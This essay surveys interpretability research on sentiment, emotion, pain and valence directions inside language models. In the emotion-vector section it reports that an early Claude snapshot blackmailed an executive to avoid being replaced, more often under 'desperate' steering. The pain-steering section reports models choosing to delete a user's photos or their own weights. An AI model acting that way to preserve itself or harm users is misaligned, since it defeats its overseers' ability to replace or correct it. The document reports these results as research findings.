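Given this evidence, we should expect an evaluative direction in any system that learns from large amounts of human writing. GloVe and the embedding matrices of several families of language models have one. Finding such a direction in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model wants anything. When researchers take a difference of means between good and bad examples, the result probably reflects connotation in part, and they need to show that it reflects more than that.

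Osgood's team believed that in people the evaluative factor rests on the "bedrock of rewards and punishments". A person learns that fire hurts, and the word "fire" then takes on an unpleasant connotation. A language model instead learns the connotations of "pain" and "praise" first, in pre-training, and receives rewards later, if at all. Reinforcement learning could then build on the evaluative direction that is already there, which is close to what Han and colleagues propose for their functional welfare axis. Because the axis can acquire new uses, its origin in text does not show that a model never acts on it.

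Kozlowski and colleagues find it encouraging for safety that features such as kind–cruel and safe–unsafe may share a few dimensions, because this could make them easier to find and audit. But the overlap makes a single score harder to interpret, since a rise along the shared component might mean that the model represents something as safer, kinder or just prettier. The component also inherits an average standard from everyone who wrote the training text, and that standard may reverse in areas where a normally bad property is desirable.

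Sentences that describe a good outcome in unpleasant words, or the reverse, can help separate connotation from how good the outcome is. "The drug killed the tumour" describes an excellent outcome, but "killed" and "tumour" surely rank among the more unpleasant words in any set of norms. A direction that only adds up connotations should give the sentence a low score. A direction in the embedding matrix has the same limit, because the matrix holds each word separately. Later layers combine words, so a goodness direction there could in principle track how good the outcome is.

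## Sentiment: whether a passage is favourable

*Sentiment* is how favourable or unfavourable a passage is towards its subject. It can differ from how good the events in the passage are, as when a critic praises a film about a famine. Sentiment also belongs to the whole passage, whereas connotation belongs to single words. For example, "not bad at all" is mild praise, even though "not" and "bad" are negative words.

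Researchers mostly study sentiment with reviews, because a reviewer's job is to give a verdict. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. A simplified version, SST-2, uses only the labels positive and negative.

### A direction from sixty adjectives

Tigges and colleagues did the early work that most later researchers build on. They wrote a template in which someone calls a film, say, "incredible" and "enjoyed" it, or "horrible" and "hated" it. They then looked for a direction separating the activations at thirty positive adjectives from those at thirty negative ones. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models that are very small by current standards, with between 85 million and 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

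The direction also tracked sentiment in quite different text. The researchers used it in GPT-2 to score words from ordinary web pages, then had GPT-4 label the top and bottom 0.1% in context. The labels matched the scores for 78% to 89% of these words, depending on which of the five methods had produced the direction.

They also tested whether models use the direction. In Pythia-1.4B, they took pairs of favourable and unfavourable phrases from real reviews and swapped only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The swap reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time when the direction came from a method that searches for the line with the most effect on the answer, compared with 17.4% for the difference of means and 0.6% for a random direction. The directions from the first two methods had a cosine of 0.87 in GPT-2's first layer, so similar directions can have quite different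 effects.

The swaps worked best near the middle of the network. If the direction recorded only the connotations of words, we would expect the swaps to work best at the first layer, since each word's starting vector already contains its connotations.

### Storage at commas and names

In the best-known experiment, Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and that had at least one comma. When they removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

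They then removed the direction at the commas alone. Performance fell by 18 points, nearly half of the total effect, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model seems to store a clause's sentiment at the comma that ends it and read it from there later. Replacing the commas' entire activations with the average comma activation lowered performance by 19 points, so almost everything about the commas that mattered for this task lay along that one direction.

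Names can also store a summary of sentiment. In another set of prompts, John loves parties, Mark hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to say how one of them feels. Pythia-2.8B used information stored at the comma after each person's preference and at the later repetition of the name. The stored summary mattered more when the preference was further back in the text. When the rest of the story followed the preference immediately, the full stop after the preference had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase itself. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, it had 1.15 times the effect. Measuring a sentiment direction only at emotional words therefore misses much of the information the model later uses.

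This experiment also extends the definition of sentiment to include a character's attitude. Mark dislikes parties, but the passage itself is neutral about them. If the same direction represents both the writer's attitudes and a character's, it tracks something broader than the writer's opinion.

Tigges and colleagues were unsure whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or just the first principal component of several directions for different tasks, and they suspected that it would split into more specific features. They also could not say whether good and bad are opposite ends of one line. They had found another direction for how emotionally loaded a word is, regardless of whether it is positive or negative. Adding the sentiment direction to that one gives a direction for "positive", and subtracting it gives one for "negative", so the same plane can be described by sentiment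 and emotional intensity or by "positive" and "negative".

### The same event in different tones

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. They used GPT-4o to write texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event had a positive and a negative version for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and each of four audiences, including specialists and children. They ran the resulting 3,536 texts through a Llama, a Mistral and a Gemma model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

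For each event and style, the researchers subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's. The average difference pointed in almost the same direction across tones and audiences, with median cosines between 0.953 and 0.975. But this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference.

An average of differences can define a very stable direction that leaves out most of each individual difference. Suppose one event gives the difference (1, 2) and another gives (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Each difference has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, and only 1 of that, or 20%, lies along the average.

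After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the texts' tone or audience from what remained of the difference between the two versions of an event, more often than with shuffled labels. They also used the part that encodes tone to steer Llama, for instance from formal to casual. A blind GPT-4o judge found the steered text closer to the target tone than the comparison text in 92.8% of pairs, and the outcome stayed positive or negative as requested in 150 of 152 texts. Tone and polarity are therefore partly separable. Much of the remainder presumably reflects plain differences in content between the two versions, so the 70% to 83% that lies off the main direction should not all be counted as sentiment.

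The design also changes the outcome along with the sentiment. In the negative versions, the restaurant explained the change badly and people had to wait. The shared direction could therefore track either sentiment or outcome.

### Good news and bad news

The same is true of *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026), which tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Venkatesh wrote 100 sets of three messages. In one set, the user has got into a dream PhD programme, been rejected from it, or merely received an email about it. The score was how much more likely the model was to start its reply with words like "congratulations" and "glad" than with words like "okay", "noted" and "sorry". *Sign accuracy* is the share of messages that moved this score in the right direction from the neutral version.

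| Model | Good news | Bad news | Both right for the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 95% | 85% |

Venkatesh uses the last column to argue that the models respond to more than the topic. That seems right, since a model that responded only to the topic would move the same way for both messages. But the column adds little to the first two. If errors on good and bad news were unrelated, it would equal the product of the other two columns, which is 70%, 79% and 85% for the three rows.

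His main finding comes from patching activations from the good or bad message into the run on the neutral one, layer by layer. The layer with the largest effect was typically 14% to 27% of the way through the network for bad news and 53% to 66% for good news. He concludes that the models handle good and bad news through distinct processes rather than as the ends of one axis.

But he also offers a simpler explanation: words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough for early layers to pick up without much context. In that case, bad news could register in earlier layers but along the same direction as good news. His steering results tend to support this. Adding the good-news direction to neutral messages made the score more positive for 92% to 100% of them, and subtracting it made the score more negative for 70% to 84%. The separate bad-news direction had a weak effect in the Qwen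 models and the reverse of the expected effect in Llama. So the best way he found to steer towards bad news was to subtract the good-news direction.

### An axis from nine emotions

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* builds its direction from nine very short stories rather than from reviews, with one story for each of eight emotions and one neutral. In the disgust story, someone finds mouldy leftovers in the fridge, and in the tenderness story, a grandparent brushes hair from a sleeping child's face. A model paraphrased each story 50 times, and the last-token activations were averaged for each emotion. The direction is the first principal component of the nine averages, and it accounts for about half of the variation among them.

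In Qwen3-4B, this axis separated favourable from unfavourable film reviews in SST-2 with an AUROC of 0.832. The AUROC was 0.857 for longer film reviews, 0.927 for tweets and 0.938 for Yelp business reviews, though some of these figures may come from other Qwen models. When the team replaced the stories' content words with nonsense words, the SST-2 figure fell to about 0.52, so the axis depends on meaning rather than sentence structure.

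A score of 0.832 is impressive transfer from stories that contain no verdicts, but less so as a way to measure sentiment. The team compares it with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, but its supplementary results give 0.951 for such a classifier. By those results, the nine stories work about as well as between 80 and 100 labelled reviews.

It is also unclear how specific the axis is. The team used the same recipe to build axes for 20 other concepts, such as urgency, envy and concreteness, and tested each axis on the stories for the other concepts. The average AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.97 for axes tested on their own concepts. The 0.83 is inflated because the team chose whichever sign worked better, but axes for different concepts evidently overlap a lot.

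The recipe did not work in every model. The team used it to score descriptions of 28 emotional video clips in 14 models with 560 million to 32 billion parameters, then compared the scores with viewers' ratings of how pleasant the clips were. The correlation was above 0.9 for all six sizes of Qwen3 and for Mistral-7B, between 0.65 and 0.83 for four other models, and below 0.3 for three older, small ones. One of those three was Pythia-1.4B, in which Tigges and colleagues had already found a working sentiment direction, so a failure of the recipe doesn't show that a model lacks one.

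### The comparison with human EEG

The clips came from an experiment in which 123 people watched them while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The team averaged the recordings across participants and used them to fit a linear predictor of where each clip's description falls on the axis. For clips not used in the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the descriptions' positions on the Qwen3-4B axis.

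I would be cautious about concluding from this that brains and language models share the same axis, though the team says something close to that. The same recordings predicted the viewers' own ratings about equally well, at 0.86. If the brain data and the model's scores both track how pleasant a clip is, they will be correlated, whatever the mechanism on either side. The range of clips is also narrow. At the electrode and frequency with the strongest signal, the correlation was 0.87 across the nine clips meant to evoke anger, amusement or tenderness, and about zero across the other 19.

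Radwan, the first author of that work, later tried the nine-emotion method directly on EEG data. The resulting axis predicted pleasantness no better than chance, because joy and fear were at the same end. He needed labels to get an axis that worked.

### Removing the axis and training a new probe

When the team removed the nine-story axis from Qwen3-4B, AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, whereas Tigges and colleagues found a 76% loss. The results differ mainly because the experiments differ in what has to work without the removed axis.

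Suppose favourable reviews produce the activation (2, 2) and unfavourable ones (−2, −2), so that both numbers carry the sentiment. A probe that uses only the first number classifies every review correctly. If we set the first number to zero, the activations become (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the old probe gives every review the same score. A new probe trained on these activations uses the second number and again classifies every review correctly.

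The probe that scored 0.907 could switch in the same way. The drop was small but clearly larger than the drop from removing random directions, so the axis did carry some sentiment information. Radwan's larger losses come from a classifier that he trained before the removal and did not retrain afterwards. In Qwen3-8B, its accuracy fell to 50.5%, which is about chance level.

Even that figure may overstate how much information ablation removed. If favourable and unfavourable reviews both normally score well above zero along the axis, ablation shifts them all in the same direction. The classifier's old cut-off is then in the wrong place, even if the reviews are still in the right order. This can lower accuracy, which Radwan reports here, but not AUROC, which depends only on the order.

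The model itself does not give the answer in either experiment. It did in the work of Tigges and colleagues and in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), which removed a set of eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models.

| Experiment | Model | What the researchers removed | What had to classify afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | One direction, at every layer | The model itself | Accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 62% |
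| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Eight emotion directions, at one layer | The model itself | Accuracy from 91.0% to 86.8% on film reviews, and from 87.5% to 77.8% on tweets |
| Radwan | Qwen3-8B | One axis, at every layer | An old classifier | Accuracy on film reviews from 87.6% to 50.5% |
| *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* | Qwen3-4B | One axis, at one layer | A newly trained classifier | AUROC on film reviews from 0.909 to 0.907 |

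Khan and colleagues also controlled for how much the removal disturbs the activations. Removing the emotion directions disturbs them far more than removing the same number of random directions, because real activations vary more along the emotion directions. When they scaled the removal down to cause an equal disturbance, it lowered scores on tweets by only 1.1 to 2.4 points more than random removal did. On film reviews the extra drop was under 0.7 points and not statistically reliable. The scaled-down removal leaves much of the emotion signal in place, so these figures are closer to a lower limit than to a full measure of how far the models depend on it.

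These results suggest that models use a main sentiment direction when they judge a text, and that they hold much the same information elsewhere. So a model may still represent a text as favourable or unfavourable when its reading on that direction is neutral. It might also be possible to steer sentiment judgements with other directions, as Lu and colleagues did with an axis they built from opinions.

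Apart from a few in the 14-model comparison, these models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the models tested is a leading commercial system. Larger models may be more reliable at judging a sentence from how its words combine, which matters most when the sentence is favourable but its individual words are negative, or the reverse.

### Negation, sarcasm and the villain

Negation is the simplest such case. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples like "You never fail" and tracked the reading at the negated word across the layers of GPT-2's smallest version. At "fail", the reading was negative in the first layer and positive by the tenth. The reading changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. So even a very small model does more than add up the connotations of words, at least when the negation comes before the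 word it negates.

Sarcasm is harder because the sentence itself may contain no sign of it. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives the example "Oh, great, another meeting!", which is sarcastic only if the speaker dislikes meetings. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model's activations to control a robot's face, reports a test with 200 positive remarks. Each remark appears in identical wording after a happy situation and after an unhappy one that makes it sarcastic. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the valence reading at the main positive word was 0.22 lower on average in the sarcastic version.

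The reading therefore depends on context, but the model may not have detected sarcasm. The unhappy situation comes first, and its negative sentiment could carry over to the words that follow. To rule that out, we would need to test sincere praise after bad news, such as a passenger saying the staff were great after a flight was cancelled. If the reading drops just as far there, the model is responding to the mood of the passage.

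"The villain's plan succeeded" poses a form of the same difficulty, and none of these experiments shows how a sentiment direction would score it. The negation result suggests that the score at "succeeded" could start high and then change as later layers incorporate information about the villain. But the sentence contains no opinion, so a strongly positive or negative score would mean that the direction tracks more than sentiment.

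The good-news messages and the restaurant stories can't separate sentiment from how good the outcome is, because the writer is pleased whenever things go well. Film reviews would be a better test. One critic could call a film superb and another could call it dull, with each reviewing a version in which the villain wins and one in which the villain loses. Across the four reviews, a sentiment direction should vary with the critic's opinion, and a direction for good outcomes should vary with the villain's fate.

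## Emotion: the pleasant-unpleasant dimension among emotion concepts

A favourable film review can describe a miserable character, so the sentiment of a text can differ from the valence of the emotions it describes. The most detailed work on emotions inside a language model comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model at the time, whereas most of the sentiment experiments used small models.

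### The main axis among 171 emotions

Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. The researchers computed a direction for each emotion, called an *emotion vector*, by subtracting the mean activation across all the stories from the mean across that emotion's 1,200 stories. They used activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then removed from each vector the components that accounted for half the variation in neutral transcripts. The main findings also held without this step.

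In a PCA of the emotion vectors, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounted for 26% of the variation. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, scores on this component correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81. The second component accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the work on two openly available models and found correlations with pleasantness of 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B.

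Valence is therefore the largest single pattern among the emotion vectors, but it accounts for only 26% of the variation. The vectors for terror and grief can both score low on the first component and still point in mostly different directions. The 26% depends on which emotions are included, just as the size of Osgood's evaluative factor depended on which scales were included.

Word associations could produce much of this structure, because a story about grief contains many words that usually appear near "grief", even if that word is missing. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple text-embedding model would give a similar map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well fixed word vectors such as GloVe's could distinguish emotions in stories. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a Qwen model had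 written from the same instructions, which forbid naming the emotion. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Directions made from the emotions' names alone reached 0.75 to 0.80.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared two messages that differ by a single digit. In both, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one message and 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening, in the other. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. Averaged word vectors can't easily explain this result. Since the user is delighted in both versions, the vector was responding to the danger and not to the feeling the user expressed. This is the closest the study comes to showing a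 response to how good a situation is, though it concerns one emotion vector, not the valence component.

### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's reported preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from appealing to unsafe, and had the model choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into scores using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead normally means ten-to-one odds of winning. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

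The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words that described the activity. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74. The connotations of the words could explain some of these correlations, since "defraud" is an unpleasant word and developers also train the model to refuse to help with fraud.

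Steering gives stronger evidence. The researchers added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words for half of the activities, then repeated the choices. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the model would pick a steered activity over an unsteered one that started with the same score about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the better a vector had predicted preference, the more steering with it shifted preference in the same direction (r = 0.85).

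The added vectors were large. Each was half as long as a typical activation, whereas the same researchers used at most a tenth of that activation's length in their blackmail experiments. The model may never produce such strong readings on its own. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data" might also change how the model interprets the activity, rather than how much it values it.

The blackmail experiments show that an emotion vector can affect a model's behaviour as well as its stated preferences. The model plays a company's AI assistant and learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. In one version, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) includes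 the 72% figure in its survey of such results.

In Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative emotions reduced them, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the model's safety documentation. If that is right, a high valence reading is little help in predicting whether the model is about to do something good.

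### Whose emotion the vectors track

The same emotion vector can reflect the emotions of different characters. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the tone of a sensible reply, such as a cheerful announcement that the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Vector readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings just before the reply (r = 0.11). Readings just before the reply correlated strongly with those during it (r = 0.87), so at that point the vectors mostly reflect the tone of what the model is about to write.

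The researchers then used dialogues in which they had assigned each speaker an emotion independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, although the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each. Both sets also worked for characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2", and neither was specific to the assistant or the user.

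This complicates the search for a general axis. If each set has its own valence component, as the matching arrangement suggests, the model has at least two pleasant–unpleasant axes, and a probe trained on one would miss much of the other.

The team also looked for an emotion that stays with a character while the conversation is about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or discussed other topics. Depending on the type of dialogue, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. The study found no direction for a lasting emotional state, though such a state might still exist in a nonlinear form or in the stored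 information that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. The study also did not determine whether any of these readings describe a state of the model itself.

### A V-shaped map of emotions

PCA finds straight lines, but psychologists often draw valence and arousal as a V, because neutral feelings are calm and feelings tend to be more intense the more pleasant or unpleasant they are. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found this shape in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on activations from Reddit comments and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. They then drew the map that best fitted these distances. Neutral comments lay near the point of the V, with positive emotions on one arm and negative emotions on the other. The map matched human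 ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

Suppose the V has joy at (2, 2), a neutral feeling at (0, 0) and grief at (−2, 2), where the first number is valence and the second is intensity. The straight-line distance from grief to joy is 4, and the distance along the V is about 5.7, or 1.4 times as far. Projecting onto the valence axis still puts the three feelings in the right order. In Gemma, the ratio of the two distances was between 1.0 and 1.8 for the middle 80% of distances. Choi and Weber call the curvature modest and conclude that straight-line methods remain a good approximation.

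Because of the V, whether joy and grief look like opposites depends on the baseline researchers subtract. If we subtract the neutral point, joy gives the direction (2, 2) and grief gives (−2, 2). Their cosine is 0, so they look unrelated. If we instead subtract the average of the two emotions, (0, 2), we get (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a cosine of −1. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions, and their vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine.

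### Pain and general unpleasantness

The baseline matters just as much in *The Pain Axis*, where Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction for pain as distinct from unpleasantness in general. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 control sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad states of the world, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They subtracted the average activation for the control sentences from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the main directions of variation among the controls. In 25 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the resulting direction separated pain sentences from controls with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out sentences.

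How much pain has in common with other bad feelings depends on what they subtracted:

| What the researchers subtracted | Cosine of pain with fear | Cosine of pain with negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All the controls for pain, neutral sentences for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| All the controls for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The controls include the fear and negative-emotion sentences, so subtracting them removes what pain shares with those emotions. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the low cosines in their original method. With a neutral baseline, the cosine is 0.77, so 59% of the pain direction's squared length lies along the negative-emotion direction. Some of that overlap may reflect intensity rather than unpleasantness, because the pain and negative-emotion sentences are both more emotional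 than the neutral ones.

The same effect may explain an odd result in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, the pain direction had a cosine of 0.16 with anger, 0.00 with calm and 0.24 with joy. The joy result is odd because the cosine would be negative if pain and joy were opposite ends of one axis. However, the study built the joy direction by comparison with neutral sentences, so it could share intensity with the pain direction. The original method had also already removed much of the general unpleasantness from the pain direction. The result therefore rules out a simple opposition between these two directions, but both could still have a component along a valence axis.

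Word associations again partly explain the results. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors separated the pain sentences from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, and gave cosines that depended on the baseline in the same way. But the word vectors did not reproduce how the pain direction depends on who is being hurt. Tagliabue and colleagues scored 420 short conversations, in units of the typical spread. The average on the pain direction was 0.43 when the user mistreated the model and −0.60 when the user was suffering, a gap of 1.03. For four sets of word vectors, the gap was between −0.44 and 0.30. Scores on the fear direction were instead higher when the user was suffering.

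The pain direction is not a goodness axis in reverse, because a goodness axis should count a user's physical pain, such as a kidney stone, as bad. Conversations about users' physical pain scored lowest on the pain direction of all 21 kinds of conversation, below small talk. The researchers took the readings just before the model's reply, so the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next, much like the present-speaker directions in Claude.

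### Steering with pain, fear and sadness

Tagliabue and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-32B pairs of buttons and steered it while it chose. They had first fine-tuned the model to stop it from automatically denying that it has feelings. The table shows how often it chose the harmful button.

| Harmful button and its alternative | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
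| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the model's own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The pain direction affects these choices in a way that other unpleasant directions don't, so unpleasantness in general doesn't explain them. The fear direction had no more effect than random directions. The sadness direction had a large effect when the alternative was to do nothing or to delete the user's spam folder, but a much smaller one when the alternative was to turn on a lamp.

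The steering's effect is less clear. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so it had not simply come to value harm. It was not seeking relief either, since it chose a button that would relieve its pain with no downside only 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. The harmful choices also appeared only in a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

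There is little sign that the models normally rely on this direction. In 140 conversations, the user's insults or manipulation raised the reading along the direction without steering, but the model never chose the harmful button. Removing the direction left responses to hostile users essentially unchanged in 24 of the 25 models. However, their usual replies expressed no distress, so there was none for the removal to reduce.

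Steering along a general unpleasantness direction had effects more like those of displeasure. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered seven models along a valence direction while the models processed descriptions of different "zones", then had them choose between the zones. The steering shifted the models' choices even when the visible text was identical and only the stored information that attention retrieves differed. The effect was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers.

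In another setup, OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed the steering, but was not told what the tool did. According to Tagliabue and colleagues, the model used it on 21 to 35% of turns when steered towards negative valence, but on only 2 to 5% when steered towards pain. The figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough. Still, Williams says experimenters should look for behaviour that avoids or ends a state, and here that behaviour accompanies valence rather than pain.

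### How a sparse dictionary works

To find all of these directions, researchers first had to decide what to look for. A *sparse dictionary* instead learns a large set of *features* from the activations alone, and people then work out what each feature responds to. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It works in two steps:

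z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, z. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so many features are inactive. The second step rebuilds the activation as ĥ, by multiplying each feature's direction (a column of W₂) by its strength and adding up the results. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise a loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives as

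‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first part is the error in reconstructing the activation, and the second is a penalty proportional to the total feature strength. A larger λ leads to fewer active features.

This dictionary design is not well suited to finding a general axis of goodness. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so representing both good and bad would take two features that point in opposite directions. At least one of them would be active in almost any text that describes something good or bad, and the sparsity penalty discourages features from being active so often. Pairs like this do occur, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a theoretical paper, sets out to explain them.

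### What dictionaries find

Dictionary studies have mostly found narrow features. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) looked for features that affect which emotion a model names and found an average of 251 per model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer. However, the method sorts candidates by how specific they are to particular emotions and labels the more specific group as emotion features, so it would tend to exclude a feature that was active for all pleasant emotions.

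Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, also has separate features for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise, and one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind. They are among the millions of features Anthropic extracted from the model, and the software developer Simon Willison quotes them in a post that shares the research paper's title, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *White-Box Interpretability* lists features for harm and wrongdoing in the newer Claude Mythos Preview, such as "theft rationalization" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

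It would help to know whether these narrow features and the broader emotion vectors are active at the same time. Anthropic used both tools on that model, but Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the company did not report them together for the episodes that matter most for safety.

Tagliabue and colleagues searched existing dictionaries for Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-2B before they built their pain direction. They kept 110 features that repeatedly differed between painful and other sentences, but none reliably tracked pain. Only one of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort" was active. Some of the 110 captured negative valence in general, and these are the closest that any of these studies comes to a broad good–bad feature. But the test sentences all described feelings or everyday situations, so it is unclear whether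 those features would also respond to a failed proof or a villain's success. None of the dictionary studies isolates a feature that tracks how good an outcome is across different subjects.

### Feature splitting

The lack of such a feature counts for less because larger dictionaries tend to break broad features into narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives an example involving base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text characters.

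A simple example shows why a larger dictionary can lose a general feature for pleasantness. Suppose joy produces the activation (2, 1) and relief produces (2, −1), where the first number measures pleasantness, and all feature directions have length one. A dictionary with one feature does best with (1, 0), a general feature for pleasantness, and rebuilds both activations as (2, 0). A dictionary with two features can rebuild both activations exactly by having one feature for joy and one for relief, which leaves no general feature for pleasantness.

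Adding more features to the dictionary does not bring back a separate pleasantness feature. Reconstructing joy from pleasantness and a remainder takes feature strengths of 2 and 1, for a total of 3. A single joy feature reconstructs it with a strength of √5, about 2.2. The penalty on total feature strength therefore favours the narrower joy feature, even though the model's activations contain as much pleasantness as before. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* concludes that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies like this one.

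The pain results are an example of a direction without a matching feature. The dictionaries for the three models had no reliable pain feature, but a difference of means gave a pain direction in all three.

Reward models, which developers train to predict people's ratings of answers, provide another check. An ordinary reward model turns its last activation into one score, usually with a weighted sum, so it has a direction for "what raters prefer" by design. Yet *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces the score to a small number of features rather than one, and *SAFER* (2025) finds separate safety-related features inside a reward model. These results suggest that many features can make up a single axis, so finding many features in an ordinary language model is weak evidence that it has no such axis.

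If a dictionary splits a shared axis into narrower features, those features should still overlap. In the example, the joy and relief features have a cosine of 0.6 because both point partly towards pleasantness. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses this kind of overlap by training a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first. The new features resembled those of smaller dictionaries, so the method can recover some of the broader concepts. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) combined features into "emotion spaces" for two model families and used these spaces to predict people's emotional ratings. Nobody seems to have used either method to look for a component shared by narrow features for success, kindness, safety and pleasure.

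A single feature that looked like "good outcome" would need checking too. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained a dictionary on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward texts were longer, and a feature that separates the two groups may only track whether a text contains a finished solution. Even an accurately labeled feature may not work as an axis. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, 2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one direction.

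## Utility and preference: which outcomes and tasks a model ranks higher

The Elo scores for Claude's 64 activities are *utilities*, numbers fitted to a model's pairwise choices so that options it picks more often score higher. Emotion vectors could predict and shift those scores. Other researchers have started from the choices and looked for a direction that predicts them.

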